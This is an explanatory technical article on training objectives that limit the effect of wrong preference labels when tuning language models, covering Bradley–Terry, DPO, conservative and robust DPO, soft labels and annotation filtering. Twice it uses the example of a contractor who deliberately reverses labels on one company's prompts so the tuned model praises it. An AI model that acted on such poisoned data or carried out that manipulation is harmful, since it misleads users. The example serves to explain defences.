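# Noise-robust preference losses and the filtering of preference annotations

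## Errors in preference labels and why the standard loss is sensitive to them

Noise-robust preference losses are training objectives that limit the harm wrong labels do when developers tune a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers use these pairs to make a pretrained model more helpful or safer, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate scoring model learns from the labels and its scores then guide the language model's training. The annotators may be crowd workers, specialists or other language models, and all of them make mistakes.

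Suppose a team has 100,000 preference pairs and suspects that a fifth of the labels are wrong. It can look for suspect pairs before training and either drop them (filtering) or reverse their labels (relabelling). It can also leave the data unchanged and use a robust loss, which reduces the effect of wrong labels, or combine the two approaches. Filtering takes money or compute and removes some good pairs along with the bad. A robust loss adds almost no compute, but it relies on assumptions about how the errors arose. The choice depends on how the standard loss responds to a wrong label.

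### The Bradley–Terry model and the two standard losses

Most preference training starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every response a hidden reward r and assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change it.

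A reward model is a network trained to estimate r from preference pairs. Its margin on a pair is z = r(chosen) − r(rejected), which is negative when the model gives the rejected response a higher reward. The training loss is −log σ(z), where σ(z) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the recorded label. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards high reward, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from a fixed reference model.

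Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The best policy under that penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Z depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a margin made entirely of language-model probabilities:

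z = β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this margin as z in the same loss, −log σ(z). The two methods define z differently, but a wrong label enters the loss in the same way in both.

### Four kinds of label error

The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the true one. Theoretical work mostly assumes uniform flips, where this probability is the same for every pair, regardless of its content or annotator. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) define flips this way in *Provably Robust DPO*, with ε below one half. For example, a script that swaps the two response columns on random rows of a file would produce uniform flips.

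The probability of an example-dependent error varies with the prompt, the responses or how close the responses are in quality. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models gave the pair an average margin of 0.0027, and a label on it is close to random.

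Some labeling errors depend on the annotator. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed language models two very similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 reached the same verdict in 23.8 percent of cases and favored the first answer in 75 percent, while GPT-4 was consistent in 65 percent. Human annotators can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in PRISM, a large multinational feedback dataset, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated.

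Deliberate flips can be concentrated on one topic. For example, a contractor might reverse every label on prompts about one company so that the tuned model learns to praise it. The flip rate may then be 0.1 percent over the whole dataset but 100 percent on that topic.

Researchers also define the "true" label differently, which changes ε. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the true label as a random draw from the Bradley–Terry model, so an annotator who picks the slightly worse of two close responses has made no error. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, count any label that favors the response with the lower true reward as noise. The same dataset can have a flip rate near zero under the first definition and 25 percent under the second.

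### How many labels are wrong

Papers in this field often repeat a range of 20 to 40 percent, which comes from a survey table that Gao and colleagues compiled from work done in 2023 and early 2024. The table's entries run from 15 to about 41 percent and cover the human annotators, reward models and AI feedback of those years.

These figures are also rates of disagreement rather than error. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81 percent of votes without ties and 63 percent with ties included. The remaining 19 and 37 percent match the range given for humans on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Gao and colleagues attribute the errors to crowd workers, but the 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues treated as experts, and neither labeller in a disagreeing pair had an answer key. If every question had a right answer and two equally careful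 people each erred independently at a rate of ε, they would disagree at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19 percent would then correspond to an error rate of about 11 percent each.

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable labels are, because two people who toss coins agree half the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) finds 82.7 percent raw agreement among the human judges of MT-Bench but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

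In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report newer figures from running Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets.

| Labels | Compared with | Disagreement or flags | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human experts | another expert | 19% without ties, 37% with | Zheng and colleagues |
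| Anthropic crowd workers | Anthropic researchers | about 37% | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenAI labellers | each other | about 27% | Wang and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Cleanlab | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Cleanlab | 3.6% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback (labels by a language model) | Cleanlab | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab | 39.0% | Pan and colleagues |
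| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | Cleanlab | 47.8% | Pan and colleagues |

Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, and both bad labels and a weak classifier raise the flag rate. The SHP figure is hard to take literally as an error rate. If 48 percent of the labels were wrong at random, they would be barely better than coin tosses, yet in Gao and colleagues' table a reward model disagrees with SHP labels only 26.3 percent of the time.

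When people reread preference pairs, they find far fewer plain mistakes. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined HH-RLHF pairs on which annotators tended to disagree and attributed only 2 percent of the cases to mislabelling. Most of the rest reflected differences in taste or standards. In one mislabelled pair, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other suggestions. The chosen response claimed expertise in board games and offered to invent one, while the rejected response suggested dancing, a hike and cooking together. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a fifth of the labels are wrong in some datasets, but that figure is far too high for others, and a team that wants the rate for its own data has to measure it.

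### Why a wrong label carries so much weight

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to the margin z is −σ(−z), so each pair's contribution to the update is weighted by σ(−z), multiplied by β in DPO. The update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the weight is larger. The weight is 0.05 at a margin of +3, 0.5 at zero, and 0.95 at −3. A pair that the model in training ranks opposite to its label can therefore have twenty times the weight of a pair it ranks as labeled.

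Giving more weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label is useful when labels are clean, because training concentrates on what the model has yet to learn. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that the weighting becomes a problem when labels are wrong, because a model that has correctly learned which response is better will have a large negative margin on a mislabelled pair, and the loss then gives that pair nearly full weight.

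Wrong labels are concentrated among the pairs that trained reward models rank opposite to their labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, sorted held-out pairs by their average margin across the models, and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 16 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54 percent of pairs with margins near zero, and 96 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest margins. GPT-4 makes mistakes and may share some biases with the reward models. But a reward model trained only on the lowest-margin training pairs also performed worse than chance on the validation set. These findings apply to fully trained models. Early in training, a negative margin may only mean that the model has not learned the pair yet.

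Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong and the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 2 on every pair. Each correctly labelled pair then has z = +2 and weight 0.12, while each mislabelled pair has z = −2 and weight 0.88. Multiplied by their shares of the data, these weights are 0.095 for the correct labels and 0.176 for the wrong ones. The wrong labels therefore supply 65 percent of the total weight, and the net update shrinks the model's margin in favour of the better response.

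### What uniform flips do to the ideal solution

The weights even out as the margin z shrinks, and the margin stops shrinking when 0.8 × σ(−z) = 0.2 × σ(z), which is at z = log 4, or about 1.39. At that margin, the model gives the truly better response a probability of 0.8, so it is less confident but still ranks every pair correctly.

Liang and colleagues prove the general version. Let p be the true probability that people prefer A to B. The recorded label favours A either when A won and nobody flipped the label, or when B won and somebody did, so its probability is

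p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + (1 − 2p)ε.

The loss is lowest when σ(z), the model's probability for A, equals the fraction of recorded labels that favour A. An ideally fitted model's probability therefore differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), where p is the probability that A is preferred before any labels are flipped and ε is the flip rate. When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so flips move the fitted probability towards one half but never past it.

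With ε = 0.2 the effect is largest on the clearest preferences:

| True probability p | Fitted probability | True margin | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A smaller margin changes the tuned model's output, even when the ranking stays the same. DPO multiplies the odds of producing the better response over the worse one by exp(z/β), relative to the reference model. For a pair with p = 0.9 and β = 0.5, this factor is 81 with clean labels and about 8 when a fifth of the labels are flipped. Flipping those labels has roughly the same effect on that pair as doubling β. A developer can offset part of this effect by choosing a smaller β, but no single β restores all three rows of the table.

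The proof assumes a model fitted to unlimited data. Under that assumption, label errors only weaken the model's preferences, which is a minor problem. Finite data make label errors more harmful in two ways.

One is sampling error, because flips multiply the labels' average tendency to favour the right answer by 1 − 2ε but leave the random scatter as large as before. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the estimation error, for a loss corrected for flips and a simplified policy class, by a quantity proportional to (1/(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n), with d parameters and n pairs. Compared with clean labels, keeping that bound constant takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, reach a compatible result for ordinary losses, including DPO, after a limited number of training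 steps. They model the two kinds of example as clusters on a sphere. When the clusters are tight, far apart and well sampled, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until ε is close to one half. With looser clusters or fewer samples, the guarantee stops holding at a lower flip rate, so close comparisons are affected first.

The other is memorisation. A training set usually contains each pair once, with one label. The recorded frequency for that pair is then 1, where the ideal solution would have 0.74 or 0.56, and −log σ(z) keeps falling as z grows. A network with enough capacity and enough passes over the data can therefore drive the loss towards zero by fitting the wrong labels as firmly as the right ones. Pan and colleagues treat this as what normally happens to reward models. Wang and colleagues found that memorisation was incomplete, since their ten models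 still had a negative average margin on about a quarter of the pairs they had trained on. How much a model memorises depends on its size and the length of training, but label noise can do a lot of damage in either case. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, ten extra points of noise lowered the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's response, by up to 30 points.

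The guarantee on rankings also requires the flip rate to be uniform, or at least below one half on every pair. If annotators mislabel a certain kind of pair 70 percent of the time, as they might when the false response is fluent and the true one is poorly written, then 1 − 2ε is negative for those pairs, and more data only makes the model more likely to rank the wrong response higher.

### What annotation filtering consists of

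Some filtering happens while the labels are being collected. A team can have several annotators label each pair and take the majority. If three annotators each err 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10 percent of pairs. The team can also set an agreement threshold. Under the same assumptions, keeping only unanimous pairs leaves 52 percent of the data, with 1.5 percent of those labels wrong. Errors are not always independent, however. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that majority voting approximates the target only if each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, and three tired annotators who all favour the longer answer will agree on the wrong label when the shorter one is better. A team can also mix in gold questions, whose answers it already knows, and drop annotators who miss too many. *Deep Reinforcement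 Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labels that drift over time.

For a dataset that already exists, the checks are mostly automatic. Yeh and Li (2025) catalogue thirteen methods in *Clean First, Align Later*. One uses a language model to score both responses and flags the pair if the rejected response scores higher. Another trains several reward models on the dataset itself (eight in their version), averages their margins for each pair, and discards the pairs with the lowest 10 to 40 percent of averages. Another uses six publicly available reward models and flags a pair when a majority, or all six, score the rejected response higher. Other methods ignore the label and select pairs by the quality of the prompt or response. Gao and colleagues convert the reward gap between responses into a Bradley–Terry probability and keep the pairs above a confidence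 threshold. In their data, each 0.1 increase in the threshold removed almost a fifth of the pairs.

A filter that discards the pairs with the lowest margins removes the same pairs that the standard loss weights close to one late in training. This removes many wrong labels, but also correct labels on pairs that the reward models scored wrongly. Even in Wang and colleagues' most disputed group, GPT-4 agreed with the original label about one time in six.

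## Label smoothing and conservative DPO

Label smoothing keeps every pair and trains the model to be less confident in every label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced it for image classification in 2016. A classifier normally trains towards a target of 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all the others. Smoothing takes a fraction α of the recorded class's target and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the recorded class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others has 0.01.

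In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that smoothing brings a network's confidence closer to its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap between the two fell from 0.150 to 0.024. Smoothing also erased information about which classes resemble each other. A small network trained to imitate a smoothed network on handwritten digits made more errors than one trained to imitate an unsmoothed network (0.91 against 0.74 percent), even though the smoothed network was itself slightly more accurate than the unsmoothed one. Chowdhury and colleagues cite this work as a study of noisy data, but its experiments added no label errors.

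In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) gave 20 percent of the training images a randomly chosen label and measured accuracy on clean test images. Smoothing raised accuracy from 57.1 to 60.7 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4 to 84.0 percent on the ten-class CIFAR-10, but only from 70.9 to 71.6 percent on the much larger ImageNet. It helped even though training on smoothed labels is equivalent, on average, to training on labels with extra random errors. On the mislabelled part of the CIFAR-100 training set, smoothing reduced the share of images for which the network reproduced the wrong label from 17.9 to 8.3 percent, and raised the share it classified correctly from 40 to 53 percent. It also lowered the network's confidence on both right and wrong labels.

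They explain the benefit as regularisation. In a linear model, smoothing shrinks the weights towards zero, which limits how much incorrect labels can shift the decision boundary. The best α on the CIFAR datasets was well above the true noise rate, so they treat α as a setting to tune. *To Smooth or Not?* (2022) found that the advantage of label smoothing disappears when the noise rate is high.

These results apply only partly to preference pairs. If a fifth of the labels in a 100-class dataset are random, each wrong class receives about 0.2 percent of an image's labels and the right class receives about 80 percent. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so all the errors go to that label.

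### The conservative DPO loss

Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, carried label smoothing over to preference pairs in a short note of 2023 and called the result conservative DPO (cDPO). The loss assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε. It therefore adds 1 − ε times the DPO loss on the recorded label to ε times the DPO loss on the reversed label:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

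Here ε equals half of the classification α, because half of the mass that smoothing spreads over two classes falls back on the recorded one. The formula becomes simpler with the identity log σ(−z) = log σ(z) − z:

L = −log σ(z) + εz.

The cDPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus ε times the margin. The same formula works for reward models, and Wang and colleagues used it to train them.

In 2024, users of TRL, an open-source training library, could turn on cDPO with one setting, which Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page described as the probability that a label is noisy. By August 2026, Hugging Face had removed cDPO from that page and documented the setting only for robust DPO and one other loss. An old script may now run a different loss, so it is worth checking before reuse.

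### The stopping margin

The derivative of the cDPO loss with respect to z is ε − σ(−z), so a pair's weight in the update is σ(−z) − ε, where DPO has σ(−z). The weight reaches zero at

z = log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 2.94 for ε = 0.05, 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that margin the weight is negative, and training pushes the margin back down.

Label smoothing limits memorisation. A large network trained with DPO can fit a wrong label ever more firmly, whereas under cDPO with ε = 0.2 it stops when it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8. The network still learns to prefer the wrong response, but less strongly than it could under DPO.

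The same limit applies to correctly labelled pairs. If people would prefer one response 99 times in 100, the true margin is 4.60, but cDPO still stops at 1.39. How much this limits the tuned model depends on β. With β = 0.5, cDPO can multiply the odds of the better response by at most 16. With β = 0.1, TRL's default, the limit is about a million.

Smoothing also does little about the original problem with the standard loss, the heavy weight it gives disputed pairs. A filter sets the weight of any disputed pair it catches to zero, while smoothing subtracts the same ε from every weight. At ε = 0.2, the weight of a pair with a margin of −3 falls from 0.95 to 0.75, and that of a pair with a margin of zero falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The disputed pair then counts 2.5 times as much as the undecided one, up from 1.9 times.

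### Why cDPO does not correct for the errors

Uniform flips already shrink an ideally fitted model's preferences by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and smoothing applies the same shrinkage a second time. If the ε in the loss matches the real flip rate, the fitted probability under cDPO differs from one half by (1 − 2ε)²(p − ½), where p is the true preference probability. For ε = 0.2:

| True probability p | True margin | Fitted margin, DPO | Fitted margin, cDPO |
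|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 |

cDPO preserves the ranking of the responses but weakens the preferences further. For a pair with p = 0.9 and β = 0.5, DPO on the flipped labels multiplies the odds of the better response by about 8, while cDPO multiplies them by only about 3. With unlimited data, cDPO would therefore be worse than standard DPO, so any benefit has to come from limiting memorisation when data is finite.

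Lukasik and colleagues describe the same puzzle in classification. The standard unbiased correction for random errors subtracts a multiple of the loss on the other labels, while smoothing adds one. Smoothing still improved their networks' accuracy, but on ImageNet another correction, which builds the error rate into the model's predictions, improved it more (73.4 percent at best, against 71.6 for smoothing).

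*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) gives a reason to prefer label smoothing for examples that occur only once or a few times, as most preference pairs do. If a rare example's only label is wrong, a network trained with a loss correction memorises that label, whereas smoothing still softens it.

cDPO also differs from the likelihood that its own assumption implies. If a label is wrong with probability ε, the model's probability for the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), and the exact loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. cDPO takes the logarithm of each term first and averages afterwards. The logarithm is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. With the minus sign, this gives

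−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

The right-hand side is the cDPO loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues derive it in this way, as an upper bound on the exact loss.

The two sides are equal at z = 0 and move apart as z moves away from 0 in either direction. With ε = 0.2 and a margin of −10, the exact loss is 1.61 and the cDPO loss is 8.0. The exact loss can never exceed log(1/ε), because the possibility of a recording error keeps the probability of any recorded label at or above ε, even if the model gives that preference almost no probability. The cDPO loss rises without limit as the margin becomes more negative. At large positive margins, the exact loss keeps falling while the cDPO loss starts to rise. Because the cDPO loss is such a loose upper bound, lowering it doesn't guarantee a good fit under the exact likelihood.

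### Soft labels from annotators' votes

A team with several annotators per pair can use their votes instead of a single ε. If three of five annotators prefer response A, the target for A is 0.6, and the loss is

L = −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z),

with q as the share of votes for the majority's choice. This is cDPO with ε = 1 − q, set separately for each pair. A 3–2 split stops training at a margin of 0.41 and a 4–1 split at 1.39, while a unanimous vote has a target of 1 and no stopping margin. A filter that requires four votes out of five would drop the 3–2 pair.

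Soft labels taken from annotators' vote shares fit the Bradley–Terry model better than a uniform ε does. If the true label is a random draw from people's preferences, a 3–2 split need not contain any mistake, and 0.6 estimates the probability the model should learn. But the estimate is rough. When the true probability is 0.6, five annotators split 3–2 for the preferred response only 35 percent of the time, and they are unanimous, in either direction, 9 percent of the time. Collecting several votes per pair is also expensive, because a budget of 100,000 judgments covers 100,000 pairs with one label each but only 20,000 pairs with five.

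Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, object to how cDPO treats close pairs. At q = 0.5 the annotators consider the responses equally good, and a model could favour either one without harm. cDPO nevertheless spends updates on forcing the margin to zero. Their alternative, geometric-averaged DPO, multiplies the margin by 2q − 1 inside the ordinary loss:

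L = −log σ((2q − 1)z).

At q = 0.5 the loss is constant and the pair has no effect. For a 3–2 split, where 2q − 1 = 0.2, the weights compare as follows:

| Margin towards the majority's choice | DPO on the majority label | cDPO, target 0.6 | Geometric-averaged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| +2 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.08 |

The two soft losses agree at a margin of zero. Away from zero, cDPO pushes the margin firmly towards its target from both sides, while the geometric version pushes it weakly in one direction. Furuta and colleagues also use a larger β than in DPO, which restores the strength of the push on clear pairs, and they describe the combined effect as implicit filtering. However, the geometric loss has no stopping margin. Except at an exact tie, it keeps falling as the margin grows, so a network that trains long enough can still memorise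 a 3–2 majority as if it were certain.

They illustrate the difference with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, whose rewards follow a straight line and whose training data cluster around two of them. The cDPO reward fitted the preference data accurately, but the resulting policy peaked at the low-reward cluster, while DPO and the geometric version put more probability on high-reward actions. This is weak evidence against cDPO as an estimator, because the policy combined the data distribution with the learned reward at a fixed strength, and a smaller β would also have moved the cDPO policy towards high rewards. In their language-model experiments, the geometric loss did better when most labels were moderately confident, but the soft labels came from a language model's judgments rather than human votes.

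### Setting the smoothing pair by pair

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to count. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) derives the best smoothing for a pair whose true preference probability p is known. This is the value that brings the gradient from one recorded label closest, on average, to the gradient from p itself. Without smoothing, the gradient is right on average but varies with the random label. With smoothing of 0.5, the gradient is the same whichever label was recorded, so it carries no information about the preference. The best value lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends on how distance is measured. For p = 0.9, it is 0.1 under one measure and 0.18 under another. For an evenly split pair (p = 0.5), it is 0.5.

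Since p is unknown, their method estimates it from the model during training. It sorts pairs into bins by the model's confidence and sets each bin's smoothing to the fraction of pairs on which the model's prediction disagrees with the recorded label. This adds negligible computation because training already produces the probabilities. Even in the ideal case, the fitted probabilities are underconfident, with a true 0.9 becoming 0.82. The method also depends on the model not having memorised its data. A model that has fitted the wrong labels agrees with them at high confidence, so the estimated smoothing falls towards zero even though those labels still require it.

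A separate reward model can supply the targets instead. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the language model to match a reward model's margins, and acknowledges that this requires a reliable reward model, which must be learned from preferences that may be noisy. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address soft labels that are themselves uncertain. More recent methods estimate the reliability of each label during training. *RE-PO* infers the probability that a label is correct, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a function that assigns each pair a weight. Both go beyond smoothing because they can remove most of the influence of a pair with a suspect label.

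Plain cDPO requires no such estimates, but it assumes that one ε suits every pair. The soft-label versions assume that the vote shares or model scores are trustworthy. A single ε is unsuitable when errors are concentrated. In the case of the contractor who reverses every label about one company, a team that sets ε to the overall flip rate of 0.001 gets a stopping margin of 6.9. cDPO then trains the model towards the wrong response on that topic, with a target probability of 0.999.

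## Robust DPO and the need to know the flip rate

Robust DPO (rDPO) assumes, like cDPO, that each label is wrong with probability ε. But while cDPO makes the model less confident than the recorded labels suggest, rDPO makes it more confident, by the amount that uniform flips should have taken away. Chowdhury and colleagues based rDPO on a correction that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues published in 2013 for two-class classification with noisy labels.

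### Deriving the loss

Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss, and let z be the model's margin measured against the true label. If the recorded label is correct, training sees a margin of z. If it is flipped, training sees −z. The goal is a replacement loss ℓ̂ whose average over these two cases equals the loss on the true label:

(1 − ε) ℓ̂(z) + ε ℓ̂(−z) = ℓ(z).

The same must hold when the model's margin is −z:

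(1 − ε) ℓ̂(−z) + ε ℓ̂(z) = ℓ(−z).

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes ℓ̂(−z). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is the rDPO loss:

ℓ̂(z) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Substituting it back proves that it works. The average over flips is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] + ε[(1 − ε) ℓ(−z) − ε ℓ(z)]} / (1 − 2ε).

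The two ℓ(−z) terms cancel, and the ℓ(z) terms add up to (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z), so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives an average of ℓ(z). The proof requires ε to be below one half. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

The identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z gives a shorter form:

ℓ̂(z) = −log σ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

cDPO adds εz to the DPO loss, which penalises large margins. rDPO subtracts εz/(1 − 2ε), which favours them. At ε = 0.2, each extra unit of margin costs 0.2 under cDPO and earns 0.33 under rDPO, on top of the ordinary DPO loss.

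### A worked example

Suppose again that people prefer response A to response B 90 percent of the time and that flips reverse a fifth of the labels. DPO then fits the share of recorded labels that favour A, which is 0.74. cDPO with ε = 0.2 smooths it again, to 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Writing q for the recorded share, rDPO aims at

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which here is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, the true preference.

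The correction changes each pair's weight in the update by a constant. DPO gives a pair the weight σ(−z), cDPO subtracts ε from it, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). For ε = 0.2:

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| +3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Robust DPO (rDPO) gives more weight than DPO to pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. The correction works because it also raises the weight of pairs where the ranking matches the label, and there are more of those. In the earlier example, a fifth of the labels are wrong and the model ranks the truly better response higher by a margin of 2 on every pair. Under DPO, the wrong labels supplied 65 percent of the total weight, and the margin shrank. Under rDPO, correct labels contribute 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 and wrong ones 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.24, so the wrong labels' share falls to 40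 percent. The net push towards the better response is 0.12, exactly what clean labels would have given.

### The cost when a model can memorise

The proof applies to a fixed model and averages over flips that the model has not been trained on. Training fits the model to the particular flips in the dataset, so the average no longer predicts what happens on any single pair.

For a pair with a single label, q is 1. At ε = 0.2, rDPO's target is then 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. No probability can be that high, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. It is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −33 at a margin of 100, while the DPO loss flattens out at zero. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, DPO gives that pair almost no weight in the gradient. Under rDPO the weight never drops below 0.33 at ε = 0.2, or below 2 at ε = 0.4, twice the largest weight that DPO can give any pair. Chowdhury and colleagues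 acknowledge that rDPO moves more aggressively in the wrong direction on flipped labels, but argue that the average movement is still right because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. That argument holds when pairs share parameters and pull against each other, but it is much weaker for a network large enough to fit each pair separately.

The same problem can arise by chance in a model that cannot memorise single pairs. Suppose the model treats 100 pairs alike, each with a true preference of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2. On average, 74 recorded labels favour the better response, but in roughly one dataset in ten, 80 or more do, and the rDPO loss then has no minimum at any finite margin. With clean labels, DPO has this problem only if all 100 labels agree, which almost never happens at a true preference of 0.9.

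The correction also makes the loss noisier. For one pair with margin z, the standard deviation of the rDPO loss over possible flips is |z| × √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). That is 0.67 times the size of the margin at ε = 0.2 and 2.4 times at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues bound this noise by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded. In practice, early stopping or a low learning rate has to limit it.

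Not every corrected loss runs away like this. The derivation never uses the logistic form of ℓ, so it applies equally to reward models and to other preference losses. IPO, a variant of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, (z − ½)². Correcting it for flips gives

z² + ¼ − z/(1 − 2ε),

which has its minimum at z = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). At ε = 0.2 the target margin rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the loss goes up again beyond that point. A corrected IPO model can still learn a wrong label, but only to a fixed strength. Chowdhury and colleagues propose this version without testing it. The hinge loss of SLiC, another alternative to DPO, has no such limit after correction.

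### The error bound and its conditions

The bound on estimation error that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε) comes from the paper's main theorem. In full, for n pairs and d parameters, it holds with high probability and is of order

(1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))) × √(d/n).

Here γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest margin the model can produce. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.0066 at a margin of 5, so the bound becomes very loose for models that can produce large margins.

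The theorem requires preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, uniform flips and a known ε. It also requires a log-linear policy, meaning that the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. Training only the last layer of a network comes close to this. For a full neural network, the bound has an additional term that does not vanish as the team collects more pairs. When d exceeds n, as when a team tunes billions of parameters on 100,000 pairs, √(d/n) is greater than 1 and the bound is uninformative.

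Another condition is good data coverage, which means the paired responses must differ along every feature that matters. If no pair contrasts a polite answer with a rude one, the labels contain no information about how much people value politeness, and correcting for flips cannot supply it. Chowdhury and colleagues also require the starting model to produce sufficiently varied responses, so that they can turn the parameter error into a limit on lost reward.

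The theorem compares rDPO on flipped labels with DPO on clean ones. It shows that, under its conditions, rDPO's error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. DPO's error on flipped labels does not, because more data only brings DPO closer to 0.74. The theorem gives no bound for DPO on flipped labels, so it does not prove that rDPO beats DPO on a given noisy dataset.

### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, received the first 20 tokens of a review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team generated four continuations per opening, paired them, kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, and flipped 40 percent of the labels at random. These were the average rewards during training:

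| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

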